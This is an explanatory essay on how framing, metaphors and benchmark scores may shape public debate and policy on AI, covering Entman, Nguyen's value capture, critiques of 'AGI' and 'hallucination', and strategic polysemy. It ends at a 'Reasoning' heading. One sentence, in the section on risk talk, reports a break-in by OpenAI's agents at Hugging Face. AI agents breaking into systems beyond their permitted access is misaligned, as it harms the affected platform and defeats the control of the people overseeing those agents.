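# Does the language of AI companies narrow public debate about technology, and does framing shape policy?

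## What frames, metaphors and benchmarks are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) describe their systems with words such as "reasoning", "alignment" (getting a system to act as people intend) and "superintelligence" (a system that outdoes people at nearly everything). They report progress in numbers, mainly scores on standard tests. Journalists and officials adopt some of these words and numbers. Critics argue that they now define what technology is for, and that other questions have dropped out of public debate and policy as a result. Judging that argument in a given case requires a few concepts from two largely separate fields. Research on framing examines how an issue's presentation affects what people think of it, while research on measurement examines what a test score is evidence of.

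### Frames

To frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Much later work starts from this definition, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Coverage using this frame presented civil wars abroad as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels' actions as atheistic aggression, and favoured support for the other side.

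An invented news item about a data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models, shows the same functions in a case closer to hand. Here is one version:

> *County vote could slow US in AI race with China*
>
> Chinese firms are building 300-megawatt data centres. A US company would train its next AI models at a site of the same size. The site needs the approval of a county board, which votes next month. The project would create 120 permanent jobs. It requires $400 million of new power lines and substations, and the local utility proposes to spread that cost over all its customers.

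And here is another:

> *Households could pay for AI company's power lines*
>
> The local utility has proposed that all its customers share the $400 million cost of new power lines and substations for a single 300-megawatt data centre. A US company would train its next AI models there. The project would create 120 permanent jobs. Chinese firms are building data centres of the same size. The county board votes on the site next month.

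The two versions contain the same facts in the body, but the order of those facts and the headline differ, which changes the answers to Entman's four questions.

| | National competition | Local electricity bills |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The United States may fall behind China | Households may pay for a company's power supply |
| Cause | Slow local approval | One very large customer, and the utility's plan for sharing the cost |
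| Judgement | Delay is irresponsible | The charge is unfair |
| Apparent remedy | Approve the site quickly | Make the company pay, or refuse permission |

Neither version recommends anything, but readers who accept its description of the problem supply the remedy themselves. A fact-checker would find no errors in either version, which is why Entman thought that journalists could follow the rules of objective reporting and still pass on one side's frame.

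Entman placed frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture, and he warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. For example, a resident who has just opened a large electricity bill may read the first version and think only about its last sentence. *The Psychology of Framing*, a long research review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), points out that nobody can communicate without framing, because every message has to take one form and not another. Framing is therefore not in itself a trick, and saying "the company framed the issue" is no criticism. A critic has to say which frame the company used and what was wrong with it compared with another it could have used.

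### Rewording, emphasis and metaphor

Equivalence (or equivalency) frames present the same information in different words. For example, a company can report that its chatbot answers 90% of customers' questions correctly, or that it gets one in ten wrong. The effects can be large. Entman retells the best-known experiment, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, about a disease that threatens 600 people. In it, 72% of participants chose a programme over a gamble when told it would save 200 people for certain, but 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. Changing the units can also reframe a figure. If the utility in the news item has a million customers and recovers the money over twenty years, $400 million is about $1.67 a month for each customer, leaving out interest.

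People who react to such changes look irrational because the facts are identical, but Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports the objection that the choice of wording carries information about the speaker. If a salesperson volunteers that the chatbot gets one in ten answers wrong, the customer learns something that "90% correct" would not have conveyed. Flusberg and colleagues agree with this objection and regard many framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different things.

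Emphasis frames stress different considerations, as the two data-centre stories do, or as when one report treats a rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public order. According to Brugman, they make up about nine in ten of the frames tested in experiments on political communication. They are also harder to interpret. The two invented stories are unusual because both keep all the facts. A real story about competition with China might well leave out the utility's plan for the $400 million. A reader who then favours the site may simply not know about the bill, which makes it hard to tell an effect of framing from an effect of missing information. Some researchers would give up studying emphasis frames for this reason, and because their effects overlap with agenda setting, in which coverage of a topic makes it seem important. The counterargument is that politicians and journalists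 seldom limit themselves to rewording, so experiments on rewording alone would miss most of what happens in public debate. That seems right, but researchers still need to specify exactly what differed between the texts in each study.

A metaphor describes one thing as another. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) defines a metaphorical frame as a metaphor that serves one or more of Entman's functions. For example, describing AI development as a race makes coming second the problem and speed the remedy. *AI is Like…*, a review of comparisons for AI and their consequences for policy, lists 55, including a brain, a tool, an alien, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. Some metaphors include a factual claim, as in a copyright dispute that the review recounts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the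 systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Others answered that the systems keep no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that the training was lawful. The dispute is partly about law and partly about what a model stores, which an engineer can check.

Scholars often class metaphor as emphasis, since it too highlights some features and hides others. Flusberg and colleagues find the two-way division too coarse, and metaphor merits separate treatment because a text can frame a subject metaphorically without using a metaphorical word. Brugman and colleagues give the example of election coverage that dwells on who leads in the polls, which presents the election as a race even if the reporter never writes "neck and neck". Likewise, if the first data-centre headline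 did not include "race", the opening sentences would still set an American site against Chinese ones.

Brugman and colleagues describe a study of how often Barack Obama and George W. Bush used the metaphor of government as a nurturing parent in their speeches. Both men's speeches contained similar numbers of metaphorical words, but Obama's contained more of the underlying ideas. In Brugman and colleagues' own pooled analysis of experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, both metaphorical words and metaphorical ideas shifted beliefs and attitudes, but the ideas shifted them more. A search for the word "race" could therefore miss the more persuasive instances of that metaphor.

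### Benchmarks and how they produce a score

Saying who is ahead in a race requires a metric. *AI is Like…* notes that the definition of AI one adopts affects which metrics one uses to compare countries, and so which country appears to lead. In the broad sense that public debate requires, a metric is any number used to represent success or progress, such as a test score, the computing power behind a model, or the number of people who use it each week. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly to mean the rule that turns a system's answers into a single score.

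A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers has to adopt it as a shared framework for comparison. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) extends their definition to tests in which people interact with the system.

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a convenient example. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, separate it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short word problems) and a metric (exact match with the right answer). Suppose one problem reads: a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30; how many remain? The tester gives the problem to the model. A program picks the final answer out of the reply and compares it with the stored answer,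 18. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. After the last problem the tester computes

score = number of matches ÷ number of problems

so that 930 matches on 1,000 problems make 93%. The route to the answer makes no difference. A model that works out the problem gets the point, and so does a model that met the problem and its answer during training. A model that reasons soundly and slips in the last subtraction gets nothing. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score.

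This is crude, but it solved a real problem. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to work on speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A critic had accused the field of favoring glamorous theory over performance. The response was to give all competitors the same data, the same narrow task and a neutral scorer. Benchmarks therefore began as a remedy for hype, though some critics treat them as a source of it.

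Most people learn about benchmark results second or third hand. A company announces a model with a selection of scores, and news reports repeat a few of them. Along the way, "93% on GSM8K" may become "better at reasoning", with no mention that the test consists of grade-school math word problems. Researchers have begun to study which scores companies select. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds that benchmarks are used well outside research, in marketing material, deployment decisions, procurement guidelines and policy discussion.

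### Construct validity

Whether a score of 93% on school problems is evidence of "reasoning" is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality people say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers use questionnaires to measure traits, such as extraversion, that nobody can observe directly. Validity depends on the claim a score is used to support. The 93% may be strong evidence that a model can solve school word problems, weaker evidence that it reasons well in mathematics, and almost no evidence that it would give sound legal advice.

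Benchmark designers often don't examine that link. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which matters when scores are close. If the questions are a random sample of those one might ask, a score of 93% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way, so a rival model's score of 94% isn't enough to show that it is better.

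These percentages are fairly rough, since reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. An article that omits evidence of validity may also describe a good test. Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no finite dataset could measure a general ability such as "language understanding", because any dataset is specific to its contents and context. They accept that such benchmarks are useful but object to the word "general". Even if they are right, people can still learn a good deal from a score, as long as they limit their claims to the tasks tested.

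### Changing minds and narrowing what people consider

A frame or a metric can affect the public in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can move people for or against something. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. It can also cause narrowing, which means that people consider a smaller range of purposes, problems or policy options.

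In Entman's account, the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991 was narrow. The news covered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians argued hard over that choice but did not discuss negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, which journalists did not regard as newsworthy. Without coverage, negotiation won few supporters, so politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. The debate would have been just as narrow if the public had split evenly between the two remedies.

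The data-centre stories could produce the same pattern. If half the county read about China and the other half about electricity bills, a poll asking whether people want the site would find a divided and apparently lively public. Yet neither story covers what the company's models are for, how much water the site would use, or whether a university or hospital should get a share of the computing power. Residents asked to list what the county might do could name five options on average before the coverage and two after it, while support for the site stayed at 50%. The poll would not detect this considerable narrowing. Conversely, support for AI can collapse while people go on discussing as many options as before.

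A claim that a frame has narrowed debate needs a baseline, either an earlier time or a similar group that did not encounter the frame. Every text leaves something out, so a list of what one company announcement omits is weak evidence of narrowing. Narrowing is also not always a loss, since people sometimes stop discussing an option because they have examined it and found it bad. The critics' complaint is persuasive when options disappear from debate without anyone having argued against them.

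Numbers may narrow attention as words do. One way this could happen is value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for replacing one's own richer values with a simple measure supplied by an institution. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher quoted by Raji and colleagues, complained that "legions" of researchers had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms using popular benchmark data, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. But the benchmarks narrowed these researchers' attention only if they would otherwise have taken up botanists' questions, which is hard to know.

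## The argument that AI companies' language narrows debate

The argument comes from several critics. Some object to how companies define intelligence, or to what happens to people's goals once an institution starts scoring them. Others object to talk of catastrophe that crowds out ordinary regulation. Their combined case is roughly that companies describe the purpose of AI in terms of what they can sell and test, everyone else adopts the description, and after a while few people ask for anything it leaves out.

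### Intelligence as paid work

OpenAI published a charter in 2018 that defines its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, calls this a bait-and-switch. For decades, she writes, AI researchers used the term for a machine equal to a human mind, and IBM still describes it that way, including "a self-aware consciousness", but OpenAI kept the term and set a different target. Because the term contains the word "intelligence", people who accept OpenAI's definition learn not to count anything without a market price as intelligence. In her view, playing with a child is intelligent behaviour, but anyone who looks for the most efficient way to do it is doing it wrong.

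The definition does have some odd boundaries. It covers the work of a nurse who sits up all night with a feverish child but not that of a parent who does the same, unless one stretches "economically valuable" to include unpaid care, as some economists would.

Vallor makes a similar complaint about "superhuman", noting in the essay that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman even though it outruns us all. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio responded by asking whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and she concluded that they disagreed about people rather than about computers. Her argument is therefore hard to refute by building better models, because even if a system outperformed every lawyer and programmer, she could still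 ask whether that is all anyone meant by intelligence. The exchange also suggests that the vocabulary is not used only by companies, since Bengio is a scientist who warns lawmakers about the technology.

One reply is that OpenAI was defining AGI, not intelligence. A ministry that defines a heavy lorry by its weight doesn't imply that only weight matters. OpenAI also needed a definition that people could check. In its charter, it promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Outsiders can at least observe whether people or machines do the paid work, but they could hardly hold the company to its promise if AGI meant a machine with an inner life, which nobody knows how to detect.

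The reply would be stronger if readers kept the definition in mind. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it and then said that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people". Its headline used the phrase "real intelligence". The reporter went from better at paid work to smarter in a single sentence, which is the step Vallor fears. This may be strategic polysemy, the use of a word with both a narrow technical sense and a broader everyday one in a way that benefits from the confusion, intentionally or not. Someone less worried could point out that the journalist's paraphrase left out the economic test, which is the part Vallor objects to.

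Dick, Chun and Canute (2024) argue in *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* that the concept of intelligence is shrinking to fit the tests AI can pass. Developers compare their models with people on law school admission tests and advanced placement exams, even as institutions abandon some of these tests as unfair and inadequate. Dick and colleagues say that stories of progress hide a logic "requiring that everything be translated into the technology's terms". One of their examples is fairness, which machine learning specialists have turned into a mathematical constraint on predictions. A bank's program might count as fair if it approves 40% of applicants from each of two groups. But the constraint can't express other questions about fairness, such as why one group is poorer to begin with or whether the bank should offer such loans at all. The meaning of "play" has narrowed in the same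 way, from everything that passes between two people over a chessboard to making permissible moves in search of a win.

Their essay is two pages long and relies on examples, so it can't show how common such translation is. Translation also has a benefit, because a bank that writes down its definition of fairness gives critics something exact to challenge.

### How a measure becomes the goal

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) offers an explanation of why people would accept a thinner version of something they care about. Value capture has three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, they enter a setting, usually an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number. Third, this version, unchanged, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

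Suppose a school district wants software that will make pupils curious about mathematics. No vendor offers a measure of curiosity, but they all quote scores on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, so the district asks for at least 90% as a rough filter. Two years later, its officials buy whatever scores highest. They choose a program that scores 95% and gives children the answers over one that scores 91% and keeps them asking questions. The officials would still say they want curiosity. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which people describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they are living up to them.

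Rewards tied to the measure often speed up the process. A vendor earns more by scoring higher, and an official with a good number may get promoted. But the definition doesn't require rewards. In one of Nguyen's best examples, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, no money or penalty depended on a country's rank. The committee responsible published the index with a long report on everything the ranking oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose research Nguyen draws on, readers largely ignored the report and governments became intensely concerned with their rank. Nguyen's explanation is that people find a clear number a relief, because with it they can see how well they are doing and justify themselves to strangers who share none of their background.

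His closest evidence to a before-and-after test is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who looked at what happened after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Before the rankings, applicants read about the schools' missions, visited, and often had to think about what kind of lawyer they hoped to become. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, and others focused more on research or local activism. After the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school, by which they meant the highest-ranked. A school that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually gave up such missions.

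Nguyen judges the schools and the applicants differently. Administrators faced a penalty and could have complied without changing what they privately wanted, so they may simply have been responding to bad incentives. Most applicants seemed to care about the rank itself. An AI laboratory that tunes its model to a benchmark because investors read the scores resembles the administrators, and its behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone there has lost sight of other goals.

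People can also use a number without value capture if they keep control over how they use it. Nguyen imagines a future immigration activist who wants a well-ranked law school because rank brings influence, but who will give up some rank for better training in activism. The test is whether people ever check the number against what they originally wanted, which the school district never did, and whether they would drop it if it didn't serve that purpose.

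Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, broadens the idea in a way that makes AI companies harder to blame. As 99% Invisible's *The Score* summarises it, scores make games enjoyable because players can throw away a game whose goals they dislike. Employees, by contrast, get fired if they ignore their performance targets. In an interview, Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he recalls setting out to explain the effect of algorithms and app design over the past 20 years, and coming to see them as the next step in a "400-year-long march" towards turning human life into data. If he is right, AI companies are continuing a habit that began long before them.

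AI companies may build a narrow definition of a term like "good art" into their products. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), Nguyen describes meeting engineers who were developing AI to make "good art". When he asked how they measured that, one said they used Netflix data on engagement hours. He objected that this might select for addictiveness, and they offered to use a better dataset if he could show them one. He doubts that one will ever exist. People who later use such a tool won't know that someone chose how to measure "good".

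### Talk of risk as a distraction

Mulgan (2026), a British writer on government, argues in *The AI distraction machine* that technology leaders face a contradiction. They have to describe AI as transformative to raise capital, but if it is even a fraction as transformative as they claim, private companies hardly seem like the right people to guide it. Mulgan thinks technology leaders avoid this problem with seven tactics: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block.

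Some of these moves consist mostly of talk. Amplifying means issuing vague statements about existential risk every few years, which fill the news with stories about the end of humanity while journalists and politicians neglect facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Mystifying means describing AI as something like a "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase used by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A feint is a bold public proposal, such as a universal basic income, made by someone who expects it to fail and who lobbies privately against actual regulation.

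*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts readers from data centres and military AI. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) argues that the extinction narrative leaves OpenAI and its rival Anthropic poised to make large profits.

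However, Mulgan's own figures suggest lobbying as a rival explanation. He counts around 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington and puts the industry's federal lobbying budget at over $40 million for the first half of 2026. If lobbying on that scale is enough to stop a law, the talk of extinction may have made little difference. Events also influence debate. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, but also traces those concerns to an Anthropic researcher's very public resignation and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could be expected to discuss such events.

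The distraction argument also assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. It might, but someone who starts reading about AI because of an extinction warning may well go on to read about facial recognition. Experimenters have tested which happens.

### The opposing case

Without shared numbers, the public would have little but the companies' word. When a company announces that its model "reasons", nobody can check the claim until people agree on a test, and funders promoted benchmarks in the 1980s for much the same reason. Nguyen concedes much of this in *The Limits of Data*, where he calls the demand for public data an "incredibly powerful and effective tool for fighting bias and corruption". He also tells a story, which 99% Invisible repeats, about New York police statistics that exposed corrupt precincts before officers learned to game them. He admits that he got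 it from the television drama *The Wire*, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

Outsiders can check only a limited amount with benchmark scores. According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, scores can roughly rank models and mark milestones, but they are unreliable for judging the size of an advance. On a test with 50 easy tasks and 50 very hard ones, a model that rises from 10% to 50% may only have mastered the easy tasks, and the next ten points could be a greater achievement.

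In *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier agrees with the critics that benchmarks have become the main measures of progress and that laboratories compete fiercely over them. But he thinks they make the public too fearful, because so many test for dangerous abilities or for performance at people's jobs. He proposes another benchmark, with tasks such as spotting early diabetic eye disease in retinal scans with over 95% accuracy. If laboratories did compete over it, the benchmark would widen the range of purposes they pursue, though Nguyen would presumably ask who chose the tasks.

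Some new words also catch on because there is something new to describe. "Chatbot" is no longer accurate for a program that carries out a long series of steps without asking permission for each, and a reporter who calls it an "agent" may be describing what they saw it do. Marketing explains less of a word's spread if the word catches on only after the ability it describes appears, and if independent testers use it only for systems that have that ability.

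Companies disagree about these words, as IBM and OpenAI do about AGI, and OpenAI's own usage has not been consistent. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning economic value. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, uses "AGI" twice, compared with 12 times in the much shorter charter, and never mentions "economically valuable work". He writes about fulfilment, and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. A German report, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), summed up the change in its headline as "Less AGI, more power question". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing", a phrase that would fit in Vallor's writing. IBM has published *Beyond the leaderboard*, an article by its staff writer Brodsky about researchers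 across the industry who doubt that benchmarks reflect how well AI works in practice.

Critics can answer that even the warmer language returns to the company's services. Altman writes of helping everyone to be "happier and more fulfilled", then says that users should be able to "accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with our services". Rival companies can also share a question while disagreeing about the answer. Two that dispute what AGI is may still agree that the question to discuss is when it will arrive. Entman describes a similar pattern in American news before the Gulf War, which dwelt on the choice between war and sanctions.

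The public also hears from many people outside the AI companies. Lennard's objections about data centres and military AI appeared in The Intercept, a news site that needs no company's permission to publish. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* introduces a new council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which will discuss human meaning and purpose. The council can be read as evidence for or against the argument. Its organisers say that existing ethics committees deal with job loss, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety but miss the deepest questions, which is close to Vallor's view. Yet they noticed the gap and found an institution willing to address it. Vallor hopes for something similar, and cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann on the revival of cooking after the microwave oven, when people saw what they were about to lose.

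### Five claims that can fail separately

Critics and defenders often talk past each other because they treat the argument as a single claim. It contains at least five:

1. Companies favour certain words and numbers.
2. Those words and numbers spread to journalists, officials and the public.
3. People who encounter them change their opinions.
4. Policy changes as a result.
5. Alternatives drop out of debate.

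Someone who finds each claim 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But some of the claims can be true without the others. An official can change policy by copying a phrase from a company briefing into a bill, even if public opinion stays the same. Alternatives can drop out because of lobbying or lack of money rather than language. And company language could change both opinion and policy without narrowing debate.

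The claim that AI companies favour particular words would be wrong if their documents had no stable vocabulary, or if they shared one with academics and campaigners who had used it first. The difference between OpenAI's charter and Altman's principles is weak evidence that the vocabulary is unstable, since these are only two documents from one firm. Researchers were using both "AGI" and "superintelligence" before today's leading companies adopted the terms.

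It is hard to establish that a term spread from companies to other groups, because two groups can adopt a word independently for the same reason. Evidence against spread would be that newspapers used the term just as often before companies adopted it, or that reporters used it only when quoting someone. Officials also choose words for themselves. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump announced that AI would now be called "super intelligence", and Merchant guesses that he disliked the sound of "artificial". In the same speech Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, which may sound like a company slogan, but OpenAI worries in its charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

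To test the effect on opinion, researchers could randomly assign people to read about "superintelligence" or about the same system in plainer words. If both groups then held similar opinions, the claim would fail for that word. It would look weak if their opinions differed but the difference disappeared within a week or as soon as readers heard the other side. Vallor offers as evidence that when she tells an audience that ChatGPT only generates expected language patterns, someone is likely to reply, "But so are we." This is suggestive, but she acknowledges that people were comparing minds with computers long before ChatGPT.

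A critic who says that language changed a policy has to account for officials who had settled on the policy before they heard the language, and for lobbying that would have produced it anyway. The critic also has to account for governments that heard the same language and still regulated, and Mulgan names two. China introduced increasingly elaborate laws throughout this decade, and the European Union eventually produced its AI Act, which began to take effect in 2024.

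The claim that alternatives drop out fails if people still discuss as wide a range of purposes and options as before, or if the missing ones had already been rejected on their merits. The law-school research is a reasonable model because it compares applicants' choices before and after the rankings. A similar study of AI would have to find out what people wanted computers for before the present vocabulary arrived. It could not rely on asking officials to list their aims, because officials in the school district would always list curiosity. A researcher would have to look at what they bought.

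## How to examine a term used for AI

Most complaints about AI companies' language concern particular words, and readers can examine a word before asking how far it has spread or whom it has persuaded. The oldest disputed term is "artificial intelligence," the name of the field.

### From "artificial intelligence" to G0034

John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Their topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500.

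Critics regard the label as marketing from the start. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the group needed a wrapper that would tie diverse problems together, appeal to the funder, and set the work apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of feedback and control. A history column in Communications of the ACM, *Conjoined Twins*, likewise describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support. McCarthy's recollection confirms only part of this. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one reason for the term was to escape association with cybernetics, because he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. He doesn't give money as a reason, though the term first appeared in a grant application. He also suggested that a historian could look for a memorandum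 at the foundation explaining why it paid.

Herbert Simon's group preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes" to "artificial intelligence", according to a passage by Simon in Man Without Qualities' *Artificial Intelligence* (2010). But Simon found that the dictionary also defines "simulate" as to counterfeit or pretend. He decided that, in the case of "artificial intelligence", it might "prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

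In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", which were names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL given to parts of programs after the abilities they hoped the code would have. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". McDermott suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead and see if he can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding. He thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled, and by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's account he admitted to making the same mistakes himself. Simon was less troubled by such language. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, he observed that AI researchers probably used words like "thinking" more freely than experimental psychologists did, but declined to begin "a barren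 lexicographic exercise" about it.

### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

Fifty years later, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) take up McDermott's complaint in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, using tools from the philosophy of language. Polysemy means that one word has several related senses, and it is usually harmless. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich, whose earlier research they cite, gives an example in *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (Making Science Public, 2026). When workmen came to take her office door off its hinges, she asked them to wait while she took her clothes off, meaning the coat that hung on the door, and everyone laughed.

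Polysemy becomes strategic when someone benefits from it. LaCroix and colleagues focus mainly on a form they call "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a familiar word in a technical sense, the audience responds to the familiar sense, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if anybody objects. "Agent" is one of their examples. Technically, an AI agent is a program that generates text, calls on other software, stores the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google describes agents that "pursue goals" and have "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". A customer who reads this may imagine a capable assistant. If the customer later complains that the assistant showed no judgement, the seller can answer that "agent" only means a program that repeats a set of steps.

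This can happen without a plan to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to refer to an ambiguous word's foreseeable effects and the incentives that reward it, so a researcher who sincerely means the narrow sense can still take part. They compare this with the philosopher Jennifer Saul's account of unintentional dogwhistles, in which a person repeats a phrase such as "inner city" without knowing its coded meaning but still passes that meaning on. Their article is inconsistent here, because they write in an earlier passage that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker "does intend to communicate distinct senses". They defend only the later, weaker version at length.

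### A procedure

Someone who suspects a word of working this way can check it in five steps:

1. Write down the technical definition, preferably from people who use the word in their work and not from their critics.
2. Write down what an ordinary reader infers. It is better to ask a few readers than to guess, and researchers have begun to run experiments on anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to machines.
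3. Find texts in which a speaker relies on each sense. The best evidence is the same speaker using the broad sense to sell something and the narrow one to answer a complaint.
4. Ask who gains, and who loses, if people confuse the two.
5. Put a plainer word in the same sentence and see what is lost.

A good procedure should accept harmless words, since every technical field borrows from ordinary speech. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann used "memory" for a computer's internal store. According to Communications of the ACM, this was as jarring at the time as talk of mechanical brains. A computer's memory holds coded numbers, which is different from a person remembering their childhood. But a shop that sells a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory doesn't depend on anyone confusing the two, and "storage" would do nearly as well, so the shop's use of the word passes. Google also lists "memory"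 among the things its agents show, next to "reasoning" and "planning". A buyer who reads that list may well imagine an assistant who knows them. The procedure therefore judges each use of a word separately, because the same word can pass in one text and fail in another.

### "Hallucination"

Hallucination is hard to define technically. In a table of literal descriptions for researchers who talk to journalists, LaCroix and colleagues define it as "output divergence from training distribution", which means text unlike the text the model learned from. But earlier in the article they explain that a model that invents a citation is producing a sequence that is likely given its training. The earlier explanation is better, because an invented reference has a plausible author, journal and year, which is why it fools people. Engineers now mostly use the word for a fluent statement that is false or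 unsupported by the document the model was supposed to use.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In 1982, a researcher working on automatic summaries used it for complete misreadings that a program produced without any sign of trouble. The researcher thought no output would probably have been better. In image processing, researchers in 1985 and 1999 used the word for something they wanted, such as detail that a program adds to a blurry picture of a face.

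An ordinary reader takes "hallucination" to mean that someone who normally sees what is there is temporarily seeing things that aren't. Sinha, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, objects that a language model has no healthy state to depart from. It predicts likely text whether it gets a date right or makes one up. He adds that models have no concept of truth, which researchers dispute, but his point that the same process produces both results doesn't depend on that claim.

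Texts that use the broad sense are easy to find. One headline that LaCroix and colleagues collected is "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". Taken narrowly, this is a claim about error rates, which anyone could check by giving people and models the same questions. Taken literally, it is very odd, because most people hardly ever hallucinate. The headline makes sense to readers because they blend the two senses and imagine a machine that makes occasional mistakes, as people do. There is less evidence that anyone retreats to the narrow sense. LaCroix and colleagues write that researchers "retain the ability" to do so, but they don't show a company doing it.

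As for who gains, the word "hallucination" helps a company that has to explain a failure, and probably does it little good otherwise. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund that does not exist. "The assistant hallucinated" sounds like bad luck, while "our website gave you false information" sounds like the airline's responsibility. Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) similarly criticizes the word for suggesting a simple mistake rather than a systemic error for which a company should answer. But no company would choose to advertise that its product hallucinates, and The New York Times used the word against the industry in a 2025 headline saying that AI's hallucinations "Are Getting Worse".

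Substitutes for "hallucination" vary in quality. "Error" also covers a wrong sum, and "fabrication", which some critics prefer, suggests an intention to deceive and so makes the machine seem more human. The literal description in the table is worse than the word it replaces, because an unusual but accurate sentence would count as a hallucination and the invented citation might not. "The chatbot stated something false" is adequate for the airline's customer, though it leaves out that the statement was fluent, detailed and given without a warning. An engineer who counts such statements needs a name for them, but could use "unsupported statement" instead of "hallucination".

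### "Reasoning"

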